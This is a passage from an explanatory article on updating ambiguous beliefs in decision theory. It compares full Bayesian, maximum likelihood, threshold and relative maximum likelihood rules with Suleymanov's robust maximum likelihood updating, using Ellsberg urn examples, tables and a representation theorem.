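*Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (Cheng, 2021) proposed shrinking the set instead of cutting part of it off. The person blends each prior *q* with each maximum likelihood prior *p* to get αp + (1 − α)q, and then applies Bayes' rule to the blends. This is full Bayesian updating when α is 0 and maximum likelihood updating when α is 1. When α is 1/2, *b* ranges from 1/3 to 2/3, and the posterior probability of blue ranges from 1/2 to 2/3.

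| Rule | Blue after "not green" | Worst case for a bet on blue | Worst case for a bet on red | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian | 0 to 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | Red |
| Maximum likelihood | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Blue |
| Threshold of 0.8 | 7/12 to 2/3 | 7/12 | 1/3 | Blue |
| Relative maximum likelihood, α = 1/2 | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | Blue |

The worst case for red is the same in every row because all four rules retain the prior with no green balls. A maxmin agent therefore switches from red to blue once the rule eliminates enough of the priors with few blue balls. This happens at a threshold of 1/2 under threshold updating and at α = 1/4 under Cheng's rule. These two rules can't be told apart in the urn example, because the priors lie along a single line and both rules keep a segment at the same end.

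### Every rule breaks an earlier preference

Ellsberg's two pairs of bets show what a maxmin agent gives up by following any of these rules. The table lists the value of each $100 bet.

| Bet | Before the draw | After "not green", full Bayesian | After "not green", maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $33 | $33 | $33 |
| Blue | $0 | $0 | $67 |
| Red or green | $33 | $33 | $33 |
| Blue or green | $67 | $0 | $67 |

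If the ball is green, both bets in the first pair pay nothing and both bets in the second pay $100. Dynamic consistency therefore requires the agent to keep preferring red to blue and "blue or green" to "red or green". Full Bayesian updating preserves the first preference and reverses the second, while maximum likelihood updating does the opposite. The two intermediate rules in the earlier table yield the same preferences as maximum likelihood updating.

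Once green is ruled out, "red or green" becomes a bet on red and "blue or green" becomes a bet on blue, so choosing between them is the same as choosing between red and blue. Anyone who considers only what can still happen, a principle economists call *consequentialism*, must now give the same answer to both choices. People with Ellsberg's preferences can't satisfy both consequentialism and dynamic consistency here, whichever priors or updating rule they use.

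### What each rule preserves

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993), in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, derived an updating rule from people's preferences before the news. To find out whether someone would prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue after learning "not green", a theorist can offer both bets in advance with the same payoff on green. The size of that payoff doesn't affect a Bayesian's preference, but it does affect a maxmin agent's, as the two pairs show, so the theorist has to choose the payoff.

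Gilboa and Schmeidler argued for using the best available prize as the outcome in the case that did not occur. Pires (2002) explains in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* that the person then evaluates bets as if the best outcome would have followed had the event not occurred, and that the rule reflects disappointment that it did. If drawing green wins $100, the most pessimistic prior is the one with the fewest green balls. That prior also made "not green" most likely, so pessimism leads to maximum likelihood.

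They proved this for people whose preferences fit both maxmin expected utility and a theory in which the probabilities of mutually exclusive events need not sum to the probability that one of them occurs. For these people, the rule is also the same as one that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer had developed in statistics.

Cheng showed that the argument fails for maxmin agents in general. Suppose there are three states, and the set consists of three priors and all their mixtures. The first prior gives each state one third, the second gives half each to the first and third states, and the last gives half each to the second and third. The news rules out the third state. Maximum likelihood keeps only the even prior, so a bet that pays $1 in the first state is now worth 50 cents. If $1 is the best prize, Gilboa and Schmeidler's condition requires that a ticket paying $1 in the first and third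 states was worth as much beforehand as one paying 50 cents in the first two states and $1 in the third. But the first ticket was worth 50 cents and the second 67 cents. The $1 prize in the third state is too small to make the even prior the worst case for the first ticket, but $2 is enough. Cheng proved that maximum likelihood updating is the right rule for a maxmin agent exactly when the condition holds with a sufficiently large prize, which can differ from bet to bet.

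Pires found the corresponding condition for full Bayesian updating. If someone is indifferent between a bet and a sure sum after an event, then before the event they should be indifferent between the sure sum and a ticket that gives them the bet if the event occurs and the sum if it doesn't. When every prior gives the event some chance, a maxmin agent satisfies this condition only by updating every prior. Maximum likelihood updating violates it in the urn example. A bet on blue is worth $67 after "not green", so a ticket paying $100 on blue, nothing on red and $67 on green should have been worth $67 beforehand. But if there are no blue balls, the ticket pays only $44 on average.

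*Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) introduced threshold updating to economics, using it to model investors learning about asset returns. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach, 2022) later supplied axioms for it and let the threshold vary with the event. The central axiom requires anyone who keeps a prior to also keep every prior that gave the news a higher probability. Cheng's rule can violate this axiom because it depends on the shape of the set of priors as well as on the likelihoods.

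An intermediate rule can also lead to choices that neither extreme would produce. Kovach describes an urn of red, blue and yellow balls with these three priors and all their mixtures:

| Prior | Red | Blue | Yellow | Red after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | 45% | 10% | 50% |
| Second | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Third | 10% | 30% | 60% | 25% |

After the agent learns "not yellow", full Bayesian updating gives a probability of red between 25% and 75%, and maximum likelihood updating gives 50%. A maxmin agent is indifferent between red and blue under both rules. A threshold of 0.72 excludes the third prior but keeps the second, so the probability of red ranges from about 42% to 75% and the agent strictly prefers red.

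The choice of rule also matters in applications. Economists designed a scheme in which a sender persuades a listener with deliberately ambiguous messages, and it beats every unambiguous scheme when the listener is a full Bayesian. Cheng found that it does worse than the best unambiguous scheme if the listener leans even slightly toward maximum likelihood. A redesigned version still works because every possible version of the message generator is equally likely to send a given message, which gives the listener no grounds for discarding any of them.

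### When any news makes things worse

Updating a set of priors can turn a known probability into an unknown one. Tang (2020) gives an example in *A Theory of Updating Ambiguous Information*, using a fair coin and an urn of 100 balls, each red or blue in unknown proportion. A bet pays $20 if the coin lands tails. Before any payout, the bettor sees a message reading "tails" or "heads". The message is correct if a ball drawn from the urn is red and wrong if it is blue.

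Let *r* be the share of red balls. The chance of tails together with the message "tails" is r/2, and the chance of heads with that message is (1 − r)/2. The probability of tails is therefore *r* after the message "tails" and 1 − r after "heads", and either could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who was certain that the chance of tails was one half now has no idea what it is, whichever message appeared. Statisticians call this widening *dilation*. A maxmin agent's valuation of the bet falls from $10 to zero either way, so an agent who foresaw this would pay almost $10 to avoid the message. This could not happen to a Bayesian, whose possible posteriors average to the prior.

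Critics usually direct this complaint at full Bayesian updating, but discarding priors doesn't help in this example. The message "tails" has probability one half however many red balls there are, so the maximum likelihood, threshold and relative maximum likelihood rules all keep the whole set.

After the message "tails", the bet wins exactly when the ball is red. It has become a bet on an ambiguous urn, so people who dislike such bets have a reason to value it less, as the maxmin agent does. But they could also have ignored the message and kept their original estimate of one half. Tang notes that ambiguity-averse people in one experiment typically did not lower their valuation.

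Tang's own rule avoids dilation by using, for each state, the highest likelihood that any prior allows. The message "tails" is certain if the coin shows tails and all the balls are red, or if the coin shows heads and all the balls are blue. The two likelihoods are equal, so the probability of tails stays at one half. However, the rule combines likelihoods from urns that can't both exist. In a three-state example of Tang's, it gives each state a probability of one third, although every prior in the set gives the first state four ninths after updating.

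Dilation can arise in applied research as well as from contrived messages. For *Bayesian Learning for a Class of Priors with Prescribed Marginals* (2006), Held, Kriegler and Augustin questioned half a dozen users of models for climate research. All would give a probability distribution for an individual parameter, but most could say little about how the parameters were correlated. Held and colleagues therefore built a set of priors that fixed each parameter's distribution and allowed any correlation. Full Bayesian updating of this set gave them no useful information over a large range of possible observations.

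### When no news makes a difference

A different problem arises when the set is very wide at the start. Hill (2022), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, considers a venture capitalist who thinks a new drug's cure rate could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose the drug then cures 75 of the first 100 patients. Under full Bayesian updating, the range for the next patient can still be 0 to 1 because, however large the sample, the set includes priors that it would barely change. For example, a prior equivalent to having already seen one cure and 9,999 failures gives the next patient a 76 in 10,100 chance of being cured, which is less than 1%. This failure to learn is known as *belief inertia*. Maximum likelihood updating instead gives exactly 75%, which leaves no uncertainty about the cure rate after only 100 patients.

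Belief inertia comes from priors that barely move in response to new data, and not simply from the width of the range. Suppose every prior in the set carries as much weight as 20 earlier patients, with any mix of cures and failures among them. Before the trial, the forecasts still run from 0 to 1. Afterwards they run from 75/120 to 95/120, or about 63% to 79%. This is a good reply to the complaint, but a completely ignorant person has no basis for choosing the number 20.

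Threshold updating can also avoid inertia. If the investor treats each possible cure rate as a separate candidate and keeps those under which the results are at least a tenth as likely as under the best candidate, cure rates from about 65% to 83% remain.

Hill solves this by giving the investor a nested family of sets of priors, with larger sets for beliefs held more confidently, and a separate threshold for each level of confidence. The trial might justify high confidence that the cure rate is at least 25% but only limited confidence that it is at least 60%. Full Bayesian, maximum likelihood and threshold updating are special cases of this approach.

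The nested sets also help after a surprise. In August 2007 the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs described market moves of 25 standard deviations on several days in a row. If an investor has only one precise model, all the simpler rules reduce to Bayes' rule and the investor keeps that model. Under Hill's rule, the investor drops the beliefs held with least confidence and uses a wider set of priors. This flexibility requires a family of sets and thresholds, which makes the rule harder to test.

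### When one observation settles too much

Maximum likelihood updating can discard a prior that gave the observed event only slightly less probability than the best prior did. In another of Kovach's examples, an investor consults three experts about whether the economy will grow, stay constant or shrink, and then learns that it is not growing.

| Expert | Grow | Constant | Shrink | Probability of "not growing" | Shrink, given "not growing" |
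|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7/12 | 4/12 | 1/12 | 42% | 20% |
| Second | 2/12 | 8/12 | 2/12 | 83% | 20% |
| Third | 1/12 | 4/12 | 7/12 | 92% | 64% |

Under maximum likelihood, the investor listens only to the third expert and puts the chance of a shrinking economy at 64%. The investor ignores the second expert, who had also predicted the news well. With a threshold of 0.8, the investor drops only the first expert. This doesn't narrow the range, because the first two experts agree once growth is ruled out.

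Held and colleagues make a more serious objection, that without weights on the priors, nothing distinguishes a sound prediction from a lucky one. Suppose 1,000 astrologers each give a different lottery number a 90% chance of winning and spread the other 10% evenly over the remaining 999 numbers. One of them will be right. If the set of priors contains these astrologers along with the view that the lottery is fair, maximum likelihood updating keeps only the lucky astrologer. So does threshold updating, unless the threshold is below about one in 900. A Bayesian who had given 99.9% weight to a fair lottery, and divided the rest equally among the astrologers, would now give the lucky one a weight of only 0.09%.

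Maximum likelihood updating is therefore safe only if the unreasonable priors have already been removed. Full Bayesian updating is less sensitive to them, as Held and colleagues point out, because adding a doubtful prior can only widen the resulting range, which still contains the answer from the proper set. Under maximum likelihood, one additional prior can replace the answer entirely. Pires similarly defends keeping every prior, arguing that a cautious person would not reject one without being sure it was wrong. Pires also concedes that this is extreme, since it means keeping priors that assigned the news almost no probability.

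Discarding priors one announcement at a time also makes the order of the news matter. Suppose two tipsters assess a race among four horses:

| Tipster | Horse A | Horse B | Horse C | Horse D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Second | 10% | 30% | 10% | 50% |

Suppose someone who uses maximum likelihood hears that D has lost. They keep the first tipster, who gave this a 90% chance. When they then hear that C has lost too, they give A a 75% chance. If they hear the same two facts in reverse order, they keep the second tipster and give A a 25% chance. Threshold updating can have the same defect of depending on the order of the news. Kovach showed that full Bayesian updating is the only version sure to avoid it.

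In Epstein and Schneider's learning model, the person instead compares all the original theories with the whole record each time. Both tipsters gave 40% to the combined news, so both would survive. The set of surviving theories can also grow again after a surprise. Ambiguity eventually disappears if the person draws repeatedly from one unchanging urn, but never disappears if a new administrator replaces some of the balls before every draw, since past draws reveal nothing about what the next administrator will do. Because people in an experiment kept making choices that no single prior could explain, *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* (2016) changes the test for keeping a prior so that some ambiguity can remain even with an unchanging urn.

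Maximum likelihood updating can reverse an agent's attitude to ambiguity. *Ambiguity aversion under maximum-likelihood updating* gives an example in which a maxmin agent at first prefers an urn with known contents to an ambiguous one. After seeing equally balanced draws from both urns, the agent prefers the ambiguous urn and is keener to bet on it than an ambiguity-neutral Bayesian would be.

### Making a set of priors dynamically consistent

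Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, proved that a maxmin agent who considers only what can still happen is dynamically consistent only if the set of priors is *rectangular* and the agent updates every prior in it. A rectangular set contains every prior that combines the probability one of its priors gives to an event the agent might observe with the beliefs another implies once that event has occurred.

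Let *t* be the probability that the ball is not green, and let *r* be the probability that it is red given that it isn't green. Both range from 1/3 to 1 in Ellsberg's urn, but their product is always 1/3 because a third of the balls are red. The urn's set of priors is therefore not rectangular. Making it rectangular requires adding every other combination of *t* and *r*. The enlarged set includes a prior that gives red a probability of 1/9 and another that makes red certain.

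Kovach notes that full Bayesian, maximum likelihood and threshold updating all give the same result when the set of priors is rectangular. For every belief about red versus blue, the set then contains a prior that combines it with the highest probability of "not green", so selecting priors by likelihood rules out none of these beliefs.

Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, applied this remedy to the urn. Before the draw, a bet on "red or green" is still worth $33, but a bet on "blue or green" falls from $67 to nothing. The agent therefore prefers the bet that includes red in each pair, both before and after the announcement. This restores dynamic consistency, but the agent no longer makes one of the two choices that the theory was meant to explain. The agent also prefers a bet on red, now worth $11, to a bet on "blue or green",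 even though red is known to win a third of the time and "blue or green" two thirds of the time.

Bastianello and colleagues accept this reversal as reflecting the ambiguity that the announcement will create. They also quote Paolo Ghirardato and coauthors, who argue that dynamic consistency is compelling only for comparisons that ambiguity doesn't affect. Their argument is stronger for this urn, because the enlarged set includes priors that contradict the one proportion the agent knows. Rectangular sets are more natural when information arrives on a fixed schedule and each stage is separately ambiguous, as with the administrators who keep changing the balls.

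Another solution is to give up consequentialism. *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, by Hanany and Klibanoff, gives rules under which the priors a person keeps can depend on the options they had and the one they chose. At the urn, a person who chose red over blue could update every prior and stay with red, while a person who chose "blue or green" could keep only the prior with no green balls and stay with blue. Both carry out their plans and keep Ellsberg's preferences. But two people with the same priors and the same news may then disagree about whether red or blue is the better bet, simply because they had different tickets to choose from earlier.

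## How does robust maximum likelihood updating work?

Full Bayesian updating, maximum likelihood updating, threshold updating and Cheng's relative maximum likelihood rule all reduce to Bayes' rule when the person is ambiguity-neutral. (Cheng also calls this rule RML, but it differs from Suleymanov's.) A theorist who uses one of these rules infers a person's set of priors from the bets the person prefers before any news arrives. An ambiguity-neutral person bets as if they had a single prior, so the theorist infers only that prior and has no others to discard.

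In a 2021 draft, Suleymanov objected that this confuses a person's attitude to ambiguity with the ambiguity itself. Two people can be equally unsure how many of the 60 balls in Ellsberg's urn are blue, even if only one of them minds betting on it. Both could reasonably treat "not green" as a clue to what the urn contains. RML describes the person who doesn't mind the ambiguity but still uses the clue.

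Experiments find ambiguity-neutral people who depart from Bayes' rule. In *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009) analyzed the bets of 84 people on an urn like Ellsberg's, with and without the information that the ball was not green. Of the 32 who were initially ambiguity-neutral, 11 broke the Bayesian pattern. At most three of them did so in the way RML allows, because the other eight gave conflicting answers to two choices that were identical once green was ruled out. The experimenters had also promised to keep drawing until they got a ball that wasn't green. Participants were therefore certain to be told "not green" whatever the urn contained, so learning this was no reason to favor one prior over another.

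Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, classified 42% of their 157 subjects as ambiguity-neutral, and about a third of those did not behave like Bayesians. Subjects learned whether a numbered card was odd or even. Exactly half the cards were odd whatever the mix of colors, so RML gives the same result as Bayes' rule and can't explain why those subjects departed from it. The earlier models do have a gap, but neither experiment is good evidence that RML fills it.

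### The procedure

In earlier drafts, Suleymanov started from the bets a person prefers before and after the news. The December 2025 version starts from beliefs instead. Suleymanov assumes an observer knows the person's prior and the posterior they would hold after each possible event, and asks what the observer can infer about which priors the person considers plausible.

The benchmark prior gives every state some chance. All the plausible priors, including the benchmark, agree on the probability of each minimal unambiguous event and disagree about its parts. In Ellsberg's urn, "red" is one minimal unambiguous event and "blue or green" is another. When the person learns that an event has occurred, they revise their beliefs in three steps:

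1. Keep only the plausible priors that gave the event the highest probability.
2. Apply Bayes' rule to each prior that remains.
3. Adopt whichever of the resulting posteriors has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the benchmark's own Bayesian posterior.

The first two steps are maximum likelihood updating. The third, the "robust" part, makes the person as dynamically consistent as the remaining priors allow. In the 2021 draft, Suleymanov compares the benchmark to the approximating model in robust control theory, where a decision maker relies on a model without fully trusting it.

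The third step is unnecessary with Ellsberg's urn, where the first step leaves a single prior, but it is needed when several priors remain, as can happen with a four-color urn. Suppose 25 balls are red and the other 75 are blue, green or yellow in unknown proportion, and the benchmark prior gives each color 25%. When the agent learns that the drawn ball is not yellow, the first step keeps every prior that gives yellow zero probability. These priors give red 25% and divide the other 75% between blue and green in every possible way.

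Bayes' rule would have updated the benchmark to one third for each remaining color. Giving blue and green 37.5% each has a divergence of 0.017 from that, compared with 0.057 for giving them 50% and 25%. The even split has the lowest divergence of any split, so the person now gives red 25% and blue and green 37.5% each.

If the plausible priors meet certain conditions, the three steps reduce to one formula. Write π for the benchmark prior and A for the event the person has learned. Let P be the minimal unambiguous event that contains state s, and A∩P the part of P that is still possible. Then

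posterior of s = [π(s) ÷ π(A∩P)] × [π̄(A∩P) ÷ sum of π̄(A∩Q)]

where π̄ is the upper probability, the highest that any plausible prior gives. The sum covers every minimal unambiguous event Q, including P, that is still at least partly possible.

The left-hand bracket preserves the benchmark's relative odds between states in the same minimal unambiguous event. The right-hand bracket divides the total probability among the minimal unambiguous events, in proportion to the upper probability of the part of each that remains. Bayes' rule is the same formula with the benchmark's probabilities in place of the upper probabilities, so every departure from Bayes' rule comes from the right-hand bracket.

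### An urn with partial information

Suleymanov illustrates the formula with a modified Ellsberg urn. It still has 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, but the person knows that at least 20 are blue and at least 10 are green. So there are between 20 and 50 blue balls and between 10 and 40 green ones. The benchmark prior gives red 1/3, blue 4/9 and green 2/9, as if there were 40 blue balls and 20 green.

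The posteriors below list red, blue and green in that order.

| Announcement | Upper probabilities of what is left | RML posterior | Bayesian posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not green | Red 3/9, blue 5/9 | (3/8, 5/8, 0) | (3/7, 4/7, 0) |
| Not blue | Red 3/9, green 4/9 | (3/7, 0, 4/7) | (3/5, 0, 2/5) |
| Not red | Blue or green 6/9 | (0, 2/3, 1/3) | (0, 2/3, 1/3) |

"Not green" is most likely if the urn has as many blue balls as possible, which is 50. The person therefore assumes 50 blue balls alongside the 30 red ones and gives blue a probability of 5/8. After "not blue", they similarly assume 40 green balls.

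Only the last announcement, "not red", leads to the Bayesian answer. Every plausible prior gives it a probability of two thirds, so it doesn't help the person choose among them, and the person has no reason to abandon the benchmark. RML agrees with Bayes' rule in the same way whenever the news rules out only whole minimal unambiguous events. It also agrees when everything still possible lies inside a single minimal unambiguous event, because the right-hand bracket of the formula is then 1.

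Learning that the ball isn't blue reverses this person's preference. They first prefer betting on red to betting on green, because the benchmark has 30 red balls and 20 green. Afterwards they prefer green, because they now give it a probability of 4/7, against 3/7 for red. Both bets pay nothing if the ball is blue, so the reversal violates dynamic consistency, even though this person does not dislike ambiguity.

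The expected-posterior property fails too. Suppose the experimenter is about to reveal whether the ball is green. Under the benchmark, the probability that it is not green is 7/9, and in that case the posterior probability of red will be 3/8. If the ball is green, the posterior probability of red will be zero. The expected posterior is therefore about 29%, although the person currently gives red a probability of 33%.

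The 2021 draft would have given different answers here. It treated every prior that agrees with the benchmark about the unambiguous events as plausible, so it could not represent someone's knowledge that at least 20 balls are blue. The person would have given blue a probability of 2/3 after "not green" and green a probability of 2/3 after "not blue", as if they had no information about the minimum numbers. The later version lets people be unsure to a limited degree.

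### Conditions on the plausible priors

This flexibility has a price. Not every set of priors leads to the formula, and Suleymanov calls a set *rich* if it meets four conditions:

- *Non-extremeness*: for any proper part of a minimal unambiguous event, some plausible priors give it more probability than the benchmark does and others give it less, so that ambiguity leaves a trace in the person's posteriors.
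- *Prior-coherence*: for any event, at least one of the plausible priors that make it most likely keeps the benchmark's relative odds within each minimal unambiguous event, so that the closest posterior is the one in the formula.
- *Chain-coherence*: for any nested series of parts of a minimal unambiguous event, one plausible prior gives all of them their upper probabilities at once, which lets an observer rebuild the set from those probabilities.
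- *Rectangularity*: the person can combine one plausible prior's view of a minimal unambiguous event with another's view of everything else, so that they can maximize the likelihood separately for each minimal unambiguous event.

The modified urn meets all four conditions. It would fail non-extremeness if the benchmark had 50 blue balls, the maximum possible. "Not green" would then confirm the benchmark, and the person would give the same answer as a Bayesian despite being unsure about the urn.

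In RML, rectangularity applies only to events that have the same probability under every prior in the set. In Epstein and Schneider's work, it applied to the events an agent might observe, so the theorist had to enlarge the urn's set of priors. The urn's original set satisfies the RML version because "red" is a single outcome, so the priors can't differ in how they divide probability within it.

Suleymanov suggests that people might get their plausible priors from several experts, but a small panel can easily violate these conditions. Kovach's three forecasters of economic growth are an example. Among their forecasts and all mixtures of them, the third expert's forecast gives "not growing" the highest probability, and it puts the odds of a constant economy against a shrinking one at 4 to 7. The first expert's forecast gives "not shrinking" the highest probability, and it puts the odds of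 a growing economy against a constant one at 7 to 4.

Prior-coherence requires the benchmark to match both ratios, so it must give "constant" a probability of 4/18, or 22%. But all three experts give it at least 33%, so no mixture of their forecasts can be the benchmark. An investor could still carry out the three steps. In the 2021 draft, Suleymanov notes that the procedure makes sense for any set containing the benchmark, and leaves the resulting behavior for later research.

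### How an observer can detect ambiguity

The bets an ambiguity-neutral person makes before the news don't show which events they find ambiguous. Suleymanov therefore looks at how their beliefs change, reasoning that people have no cause to depart from Bayes' rule after an unambiguous event.

However, a single update that matches Bayes' rule does not show that the event is unambiguous. Suppose an urn has 50 balls that are red or blue and 50 that are green or yellow, and the benchmark prior gives each color 25%. If the person learns that the ball is blue or green, RML gives each of these colors 50%, as Bayes' rule does. But the share of balls that are blue or green is highly ambiguous, since it could be anything from zero to 100%. The two distortions cancel because the upper probabilities of blue and green are equal.

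The ambiguity appears if the person learns only that the ball is not yellow. RML then assigns 50% to green and leaves red and blue at 25% each. Green is now twice as likely as blue, although they were equally likely in the prior and after the more specific news.

Suleymanov therefore uses a stricter test. An event is *ideal* if Bayesian updating leads to the person's actual posterior both from their prior and from the beliefs they would hold after any less specific news. "Blue or green" fails because updating the beliefs that follow "not yellow" would make green twice as likely as blue. Suleymanov treats an event as unambiguous if both it and its complement are ideal. The complement matters because any single state passes the test, since its probability after the news is 1 under any rule.

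The observer can now divide the states into minimal unambiguous events and check six axioms.

| Axiom | Requirement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Regularity | States that the news rules out get probability zero, and all the others keep some probability. | Makes the odds between remaining states well defined |
| Algebra | If two events are unambiguous, so is their overlap. | Lets the observer divide the states into minimal unambiguous events |
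| Betweenness | Ruling out part of a minimal unambiguous event never raises its probability, and never lowers it by more than Bayes' rule would. | Makes the person cautious about revising probabilities they knew |
| Submodularity | Ruling out a given part of a minimal unambiguous event lowers its odds at least as much when other parts have already gone. | Ensures that the upper probabilities can all come from one set of priors |
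| Log-modularity | Ruling out part of a minimal unambiguous event changes its log odds by the same amount whatever the news has ruled out elsewhere. | Keeps inferences about separate ambiguities from interfering with each other |
| Idealness | Every proper part of a minimal unambiguous event is ideal. | Confines departures from Bayes' rule to news that helps choose among the priors |

Betweenness is the most revealing of these axioms. In the modified urn, "blue or green" starts with a probability of 66.7%. After "not green", it falls to 62.5% under RML and to 57.1% under Bayes' rule. The 2021 draft had a stronger axiom, robust inference, which required the probability to stay at 66.7%. Relaxing it allows the person to be only partly unsure. Under betweenness, when the news removes part of one minimal unambiguous event and nothing else, the person gives what is left of that event at least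 as much probability as Bayes' rule would.

### The representation theorem

Suleymanov proves that a person's beliefs satisfy all six axioms if and only if they could have come from RML with a rich set of plausible priors. With one exception, only one such set fits the beliefs, so an observer could work out exactly which priors the person considered plausible without knowing anything about what they had been told.

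The exception is a person whose beliefs always follow Bayes' rule, because an observer can't tell whether they know every probability or none. Suppose an urn holds red, blue and green balls in completely unknown proportions, and the person learns that a drawn ball is not green. The priors that make this most likely have no green balls, but they include every possible split between red and blue. The posterior closest to the benchmark therefore keeps the benchmark's odds of red to blue, as Bayes' rule does.

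Under RML, people therefore depart from Bayes' rule only when they know some probabilities and not others. This is surprising, because one might expect them to depart further the less they know. The 30 red balls in Ellsberg's urn matter because they give the person something fixed to compare the blue ones with. Experimenters who used only completely unknown urns could not find the effect.

### Working back from posteriors to priors

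Suleymanov illustrates the recovery with a four-state example in which the benchmark prior assigns the states probabilities of 3/8, 2/8, 1/8 and 2/8. The person's answers show that states 1, 2 and 3 together form one minimal unambiguous event and that state 4 is another. Everyone therefore agrees that state 4 has probability 1/4, so the observer can measure other probabilities against it.

Suppose the person learns that state 3 is impossible and gives states 1, 2 and 4 probabilities of 9/20, 6/20 and 5/20. "State 1 or 2" is now three times as likely as state 4. According to the formula, this ratio is the upper probability of "state 1 or 2" divided by 1/4, so the upper probability must be 3/4. The other posteriors in the example give the rest in the same way.

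| Possible besides state 4 | Posterior, in order of state | Odds against state 4 | Upper probability | Benchmark probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 9/20, 6/20, 5/20 | 3 | 3/4 | 5/8 |
| 1 or 3 | 15/28, 5/28, 8/28 | 2.5 | 5/8 | 1/2 |
| 2 or 3 | 10/21, 5/21, 6/21 | 2.5 | 5/8 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 2/3, 1/3 | 2 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

To rebuild the set of priors, the observer puts states 1, 2 and 3 in some order, say 1, 3, 2. State 1 gets its upper probability, 4/8. "State 1 or 3" has an upper probability of 5/8, so state 3 gets the additional 1/8. The three states together have a probability of 6/8, which leaves 1/8 for state 2. Each of the six possible orders gives a prior:

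| Order | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4/8 | 2/8 | 0 | 2/8 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 4/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 2/8 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2/8 | 4/8 | 0 | 2/8 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1/8 | 4/8 | 1/8 | 2/8 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 2/8 | 2/8 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 2/8 | 2/8 |

The plausible priors are these six and all their mixtures. Chain-coherence guarantees that the six belong to the set. No other prior can belong, because it would give some event more than its upper probability or give an unambiguous event the wrong probability. For instance, the observer has learned that this person considers any probability from 1/8 to 1/2 plausible for state 1, though they would have bet as if it were 3/8.

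The table also illustrates submodularity. Ruling out state 3 alone leaves the odds against state 4 unchanged at 3, because some plausible priors assign state 3 zero probability. If state 2 has already been ruled out, ruling out state 3 lowers the odds from 2.5 to 2.

Other answers would have refuted RML. When the person learns that state 2 is impossible, betweenness requires the odds of "state 1 or 3" against state 4 to lie between 2 (the Bayesian odds) and 3 (the original odds). Idealness requires state 1 to remain three times as likely as state 3. The answers in the table satisfy both conditions.

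A full test needs a lot of data. With four states, ten announcements leave two or three of them possible, and the theorem requires a posterior for each. With ten states, that rises to more than a thousand posteriors. Passing the test would not prove that the person has a set of priors in mind, since someone with a misspecified model could give the same answers.

### What the model leaves out

Suleymanov names three restrictions that later work might relax. One is the algebra axiom, because people can know the probabilities of two events without knowing how often they occur together. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are women and half are over 60, but nobody knows how many of the women are over 60. Then "woman" and "over 60" are unambiguous, but "woman over 60" is not. Held and colleagues' climate priors have the same structure because their correlations are unknown.

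The axiom can't simply be dropped. Suppose the person learns that the next patient is not a woman over 60. The plausible prior that makes this most likely has no women over 60, so all the patients over 60 are men. Since half the patients are over 60 and half are men, there are no younger men. The person would conclude that the patient can't be a younger man, although the news doesn't rule this out. If the benchmark gave each of the four combinations 25%, Bayes' rule would put the chance of a younger man at one third.

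Another restriction is that the person discards every prior that falls even slightly short of the maximum likelihood. Suleymanov proposes borrowing the test from threshold updating, with a fraction κ of the event's upper probability as the cutoff. The person would then pick the surviving prior closest to the benchmark and update it by Bayes' rule. RML is the case where κ is 1. In the modified urn, lower thresholds give these results:

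| Threshold κ | Blue after "not green" | Green after "not blue" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (RML) | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| 0.95 | 60.5% | 54.9% |
| 0.8 | 57.1% (Bayes' rule) | 46.4% |
| 0.7 | 57.1% (Bayes' rule) | 40.0% (Bayes' rule) |

Lowering the threshold κ makes the benchmark more likely to survive, and when it survives, the person follows Bayes' rule exactly. The benchmark probability of "not green" is 7/9 and the upper probability is 8/9, so the benchmark survives any threshold up to 0.875. For "not blue", the probabilities are 5/9 and 7/9, so it survives only up to about 0.71. With a threshold of 0.8, the person follows Bayes' rule after "not green" but departs from it after "not blue", the more surprising announcement. This resembles hypothesis testing, a rival rule under which people abandon Bayes' rule only after events they thought improbable.

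The threshold makes the model more permissive, but Suleymanov proves uniqueness only for a κ of 1, so the result may not hold at lower thresholds. Someone with a threshold of 0.95 who thinks there could be up to 50 blue balls gives blue 60.5% after "not green". Someone with a threshold of 1 who thinks there could be at most 46 gives the same answer. Their answers after "not blue" can also match, given a suitable limit on the number of green balls. With three colors, an observer could not tell whether the person was tolerant of imperfect priors or just less unsure about the urn.

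The model also covers only ambiguity-neutral people. In the experiment by Dominiak and colleagues, 55% of subjects were averse to ambiguity and 38% were neutral. Bleichrodt and colleagues found that only about a third were averse, but their subjects had to pay a small price to avoid ambiguity.

The 2021 draft included a version for ambiguity-averse people, who judged each bet by its worst case over all the plausible priors. This version was a special case of Gilboa and Schmeidler's maximum likelihood updating. The benchmark hardly mattered in it, because a person who looks only at the worst case never acts on a best guess about an ambiguous event.

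Suleymanov now suggests giving the person a set of plausible priors, which they can't rule out, and a subset of "probable" priors, which they use to judge bets before the news. If the probable set contains only the benchmark, the person is ambiguity-neutral, as in RML. If it contains every plausible prior, the person follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's model. Most ambiguity-averse people may well lie somewhere between the two, and Suleymanov leaves finding the axioms for them to future work.

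## Which biases can robust maximum likelihood updating reproduce, and at what price?

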